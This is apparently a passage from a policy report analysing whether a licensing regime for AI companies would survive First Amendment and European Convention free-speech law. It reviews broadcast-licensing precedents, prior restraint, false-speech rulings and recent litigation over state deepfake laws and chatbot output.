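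If AliKhan had accepted the FCC's argument about the proper court, ABC would have had to wait for a final decision from the agency, which has no deadline for making one. The people who challenged Fox's Philadelphia license have faced the same wait because they must ask the full commission to review the staff's renewal before they can go to court. They eventually asked the D.C. Circuit to force the commission to act, and Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case* reports that the court ordered the FCC to respond. In another dispute in 2026, an appeals court refused to hurry the agency after a three-month wait because the law sets no timetable.

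Delay helped the government in both cases, although one concerned a company it disliked and the other a company it had left alone. If the regulator did not rule on a renewal or a petition within, say, 120 days, an AI statute could treat its silence as a decision that can be taken straight to court, and keep the license in force meanwhile. The statute could also let a licensee sue over the opening of a review without first arguing over which court could hear the case.

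Under these limits, a regulator can open a review only on listed grounds, after a vote and under a deadline, so it will sometimes be too slow to stop a company that has quietly switched off its safeguards. A failed audit could be one of the grounds for immediate action, because an auditor can repeat the test in front of a judge. The regulator would still have to leave alone a chatbot that insulted the president but passed every test.

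## Whether free-speech law allows it

A regulator needs the constitutional power to require a license, even if it can open reviews only on listed grounds. An AI company would immediately challenge that power. ABC did not have to do so to win its injunction against the FCC, because the Supreme Court settled long ago that the government may license television stations.

### Why broadcasters are a special case

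In November 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the order unanimously. The justices reasoned that when far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, nobody has a right to a frequency comparable to the right to speak or publish, so the government may require a station that gets one to share it with others.

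Five years later the Court refused to let Florida do almost the same thing to a newspaper. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his replies to its editorials against him, which a Florida law entitled him to. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the justices accepted that most cities had only one newspaper and that starting another was nearly impossible. They still held, unanimously, that the government cannot tell an editor what to print. The opinion never mentions *Red Lion*. The usual explanation for the difference is that broadcast frequencies are scarce.

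The Court has since declined to extend the scarcity rationale to cable television, in 1994, or to the internet, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The rationale fits AI services even less well. Two companies can run chatbots in the same city without interfering with each other, so the government does not have to choose between them.

### Reach, concentration and computing power

Supporters of licensing need another reason to treat AI companies like broadcasters, and one candidate is reach. A large audience alone, however, has never reduced a newspaper's free-speech protection. In 1978 the Court let the FCC reprimand a station for airing a comedian's indecent monologue in the afternoon, partly because broadcasts come into the home uninvited and children can easily hear them. But a chatbot answers people who have asked it something, and in *Reno* the Court found that internet users seldom come across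 indecent material by accident.

Concentration is a better argument. If a few companies' models answer most people's questions, a shared error or a hidden instruction could mislead millions of them at once. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld, 5 to 4, a law requiring cable companies to carry local stations, because a cable company controlled the only wire into many homes. However, a person who distrusts one chatbot can open another in a minute. The cable law also survived because Congress had not favored any particular message, so the case could support a rule about access to AI services but hardly a rule about whether their answers are true. In *Tornillo*, the justices had accepted that newspapers were concentrated, but this did not change their decision.

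Computing power comes closest to being an equivalent of the airwaves, since advanced chips and the electricity to run them are limited. But access to it depends on money, as it did with printing presses, and the government does not allocate the chips. The scarcity argument is also weakest where deception is most likely, because a voice-cloning program can run on a home computer.

None of the three would probably persuade the current Court. A license for AI deployers would have to satisfy the ordinary rules for speech, which are much stricter.

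### Prior restraint

A prior restraint stops people from speaking before a court has found that what they want to say is unlawful. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a scandal sheet over its past issues. Revoking a company's license because its chatbot had told users false things would closely resemble that order.

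The presumption doesn't rule out every license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law requiring censors to approve films, the Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof there. The 120-day limit suggested earlier for an AI regulator's decisions would probably be too long if the regulator reviewed content. The rules are looser for permits that have nothing to do with content. In 2002 the Court upheld Chicago's permit requirement for large gatherings in parks because the city had clear grounds for refusal and applicants could challenge a refusal in court.

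The reason for a revocation matters too. In 1986 the Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. A regulator could cite that case if it revoked a license because a company had falsified its audit records, but the company would cite *Near* if the reason was a chatbot's output.

### False speech and editorial choices

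Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting to have won the Medal of Honor, a lie that Congress had made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6 to 3, and no opinion accepted that the government may punish a statement just for being false. The justices distinguished such a lie from fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie injures someone or gains the liar something. Justice Breyer, whose separate opinion supplied two of the six votes, pointed out that laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm.

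The FCC's 1992 hoax rule fits that description fairly well, but a general condition that AI output be truthful does not fit at all.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Court said that a platform makes editorial choices when it compiles its feeds by its own standards, much as a newspaper does, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to improve the balance of opinion. A license that required platforms to remove particular posts would conflict with this reasoning. It is less clear whether the reasoning protects a chatbot. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person has made any expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

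*Moody* also helps governments, because the justices sent both cases back. A company asking a court to strike down a whole law must show how the law's unconstitutional uses compare with its legitimate ones. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that test in March 2026 to California's law on the design of online services for children. The judges reversed most of an order blocking the law because the trade group NetChoice had not supplied the required analysis or evidence, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). Several of the law's duties can now take effect while the case continues, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

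### Threats and retaliation

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, urged insurers to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring such groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment.

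Under *Vullo*, an official may criticize speakers and try to persuade others to cut ties with them, but may not threaten a company with government action to punish or suppress a speaker's views. To decide whether an official made such a threat, judges look at the official's wording, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat. A licensing regulator is more likely than most officials to be found to have made one, because it always has power over the companies it talks to.

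A company that the government punishes for its own speech relies on the related rule against retaliation. The company must show that the law protected its speech, that the government then took action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was the reason. The government still wins if it proves it would have acted anyway. An honest AI regulator could prove this with a failed audit, provided it had responded the same way to other companies' failed audits.

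Winning such a case may not bring compensation. When *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges held in 2025 that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### State deepfake laws in court

Laws on political deepfakes are the best guide to how judges would treat a rule against AI deception. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts satire as "Mr Reagan", published a video that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced it and signed two laws that September. AB 2839 let anyone who received deceptive election content sue the people who posted it. AB 2655 made large platforms remove or label such content.

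In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the state's AB 2839 in August. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire as evidence of the danger. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it covered fakes likely to hurt a candidate and not flattering ones. It also required no actual harm, and people who had suffered none could sue. California had not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing laws would fail.

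The state argued that satirists could add a disclaimer. Mendez replied that the required text would fill the screen in many of the videos and "would kill the joke". He also held that the law was too vague. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California had been unable to say whether Kohls's own video broke the law.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 the same month on different grounds, holding that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrode it. That federal law bars states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. California appealed. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for the law's challengers in March, lists only issues concerning AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. No decision from the Ninth Circuit had been reported by late 2026.

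In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which threatened criminal penalties for recklessly distributing deceptive media that might harm a candidate or change votes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. The state's expert agreed that teaching people about media would help them spot deepfakes but said it would cost more than a ban. The judge answered that a state may not restrict speech to save money. She also worried that officials judging the "risk" to a candidate would be influenced by their own politics.

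Montana's milder law required only disclaimers on certain negative advertisements in the 60 days before an election. In September 2026 a federal judge found that it, too, probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). She blocked the law only for the former legislator who sued and his political committee.

Minnesota's law, which makes it a crime to share some deepfakes before an election, remains in force, but no court has upheld it on the merits. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who asked had waited 16 months to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X also sued, and in December 2025 a judge rejected its claim under Section 230 because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects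 X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

The courts that have reached the free-speech question have ruled against the states, but all were trial courts. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the states' deepfake laws. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, found no consensus among them.

Mendez suggested that a state could instead forbid false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or keeps them from voting. It could also allow only injured candidates to sue. The intimidation rule would cover Kramer's calls to New Hampshire voters if a court found that they intimidated voters or kept them from voting.

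A law aimed at the tool may also fare better in court than one aimed at the person who posts. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that digitally undress people, with one legislator voting against. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued five days before the ban was due to take effect. A judge twice refused to block it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In the second ruling, the judge found that xAI would have acted sooner if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. That finding has little bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the ban easier to defend than California's laws, because intimate images lack the protection that political speech has.

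### Whether AI output is speech

No court has given a definitive answer. In the closest case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but was "not prepared" to hold, so early in the case, that the words were speech (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). The case then settled.

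That same month a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, the decision seems to suggest that chatbot output is protected. Two other suits could lead to clearer rulings. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband.

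Garcia's lawyers argued that output is not speech unless a person meant to communicate it. They relied on a 1983 case in which the owners of Blackie, a cat they exhibited as able to talk, challenged a Georgia city's requirement that they buy a business license. The judges upheld the requirement and added that Blackie was not a person and had no rights under the Bill of Rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. If courts see chatbots the same way, a license for deployers would be an ordinary business license.

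Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that free-speech law does protect AI output, because people have a right to receive information whatever its source and a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. This position is stronger, because Missouri's attorney general has already demanded records from AI companies whose chatbots ranked a president badly, and because restricting a chatbot denies answers to its users, who have rights even if the chatbot does not. Some rules on AI would still be constitutional if its output were protected, since protected speakers can still be held liable for fraud.

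### Europe's clause on broadcasting

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's members, guarantees freedom of expression but adds that states may still require "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". It also allows restrictions that are set out in law, serve a listed aim such as public safety or the protection of others' rights, and are "necessary in a democratic society".

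The licensing clause gives governments less power than it seems to. In a 1990 case about Swiss cable radio, the European Court of Human Rights held that licensing measures must still meet the convention's requirements for restricting speech. Three years later, it ruled against Austria for allowing only the public broadcaster to run a station. The judges noted that a shortage of frequencies no longer justified the monopoly. States could still consider a station's aims and likely audience, among other things, when granting licenses.

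The European Court of Human Rights accepts penalties that American courts probably would not. Moldova revoked the license of the television channel NIT in 2012 for repeatedly slanting its news toward one party. In 2022 the Court upheld the revocation, 14 votes to 3. It took into account that the regulator had imposed milder penalties first and that the channel could apply for a new license after a year.

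The licensing clause in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights names broadcasting, television and cinema, and the European Court of Human Rights has not extended it to chatbots. The judges read the Convention in light of present conditions, so they might treat a service that streams the same AI-made programs to everyone as television. A chatbot that writes a different answer for each user is harder to bring under the clause. A government could require a license without relying on the clause, because Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints outright, but it would have to prove that the license was necessary.

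A licensing law would also have to define its grounds for refusing a license precisely. Polish courts once refused to register two periodicals because their titles were "in conflict with reality", including one that called Germany a thousand-year-old enemy of Poland. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland because no publisher could have foreseen that the registration rules required a truthful title. A license that required AI output to be true would invite the same objection.

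EU members face another obstacle. The Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 bars them from requiring prior authorization just to provide an online service, and a commercial chatbot probably counts as one. The EU could change the directive, which no longer binds Britain because it has left the EU.

### Which designs would survive

| Design | United States | Europe, under Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
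| License conditional on truthful output | Almost certain to fail | Likely to fail unless the falsehoods are narrowly defined and harmful |
| Labeling duty | Likely to fail for political speech and satire; better odds for hidden marks | Likely to survive with exceptions for satire and art |
| Duty to keep safeguards | Good odds if it concerns consent, identity checks and records | Likely to survive if proportionate |
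| Ban on fraud | Survives | Survives |

A ban on fraud is safest under free-speech law because the Constitution has never protected fraud, but prosecutors can already enforce such a ban without a licensing system.

A condition requiring truthful output is the least likely to survive a free-speech challenge in both legal systems. In the United States, the part most likely to survive is a rule against knowingly giving false voting instructions. A regulator could extend that rule to a company that ignores an election office's correction.

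Whether a labeling requirement is lawful depends on who must add the label and to what. Coleman (2026), a free-speech advocate, told Kentucky legislators that courts often reject requirements to make subjective or burdensome disclosures, and that watermark rules raise this problem. A visible warning across a satirist's video is the kind of label that failed in California. A hidden mark in a commercial generator's files does not interrupt anyone's message, and courts are more lenient when a business must disclose plain facts about its product. The Ninth Circuit may soon show how lenient in a case over a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. xAI failed to get an injunction against the law, and the state is defending that result on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

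A duty to keep safeguards is the best choice for an American license, though much depends on the wording. Requiring a voice generator to get consent before it copies a real person's voice resembles existing laws against using someone's likeness. Requiring it to refuse "misleading political content" would raise the same problems as AB 2839. Audits should require test results and records, not the company's opinion of which content is harmful, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of California's children's online safety law that required such opinions. Even a well-drafted duty would be easier to defend as an ordinary law with fines, because a company could not then challenge it as a prior restraint.
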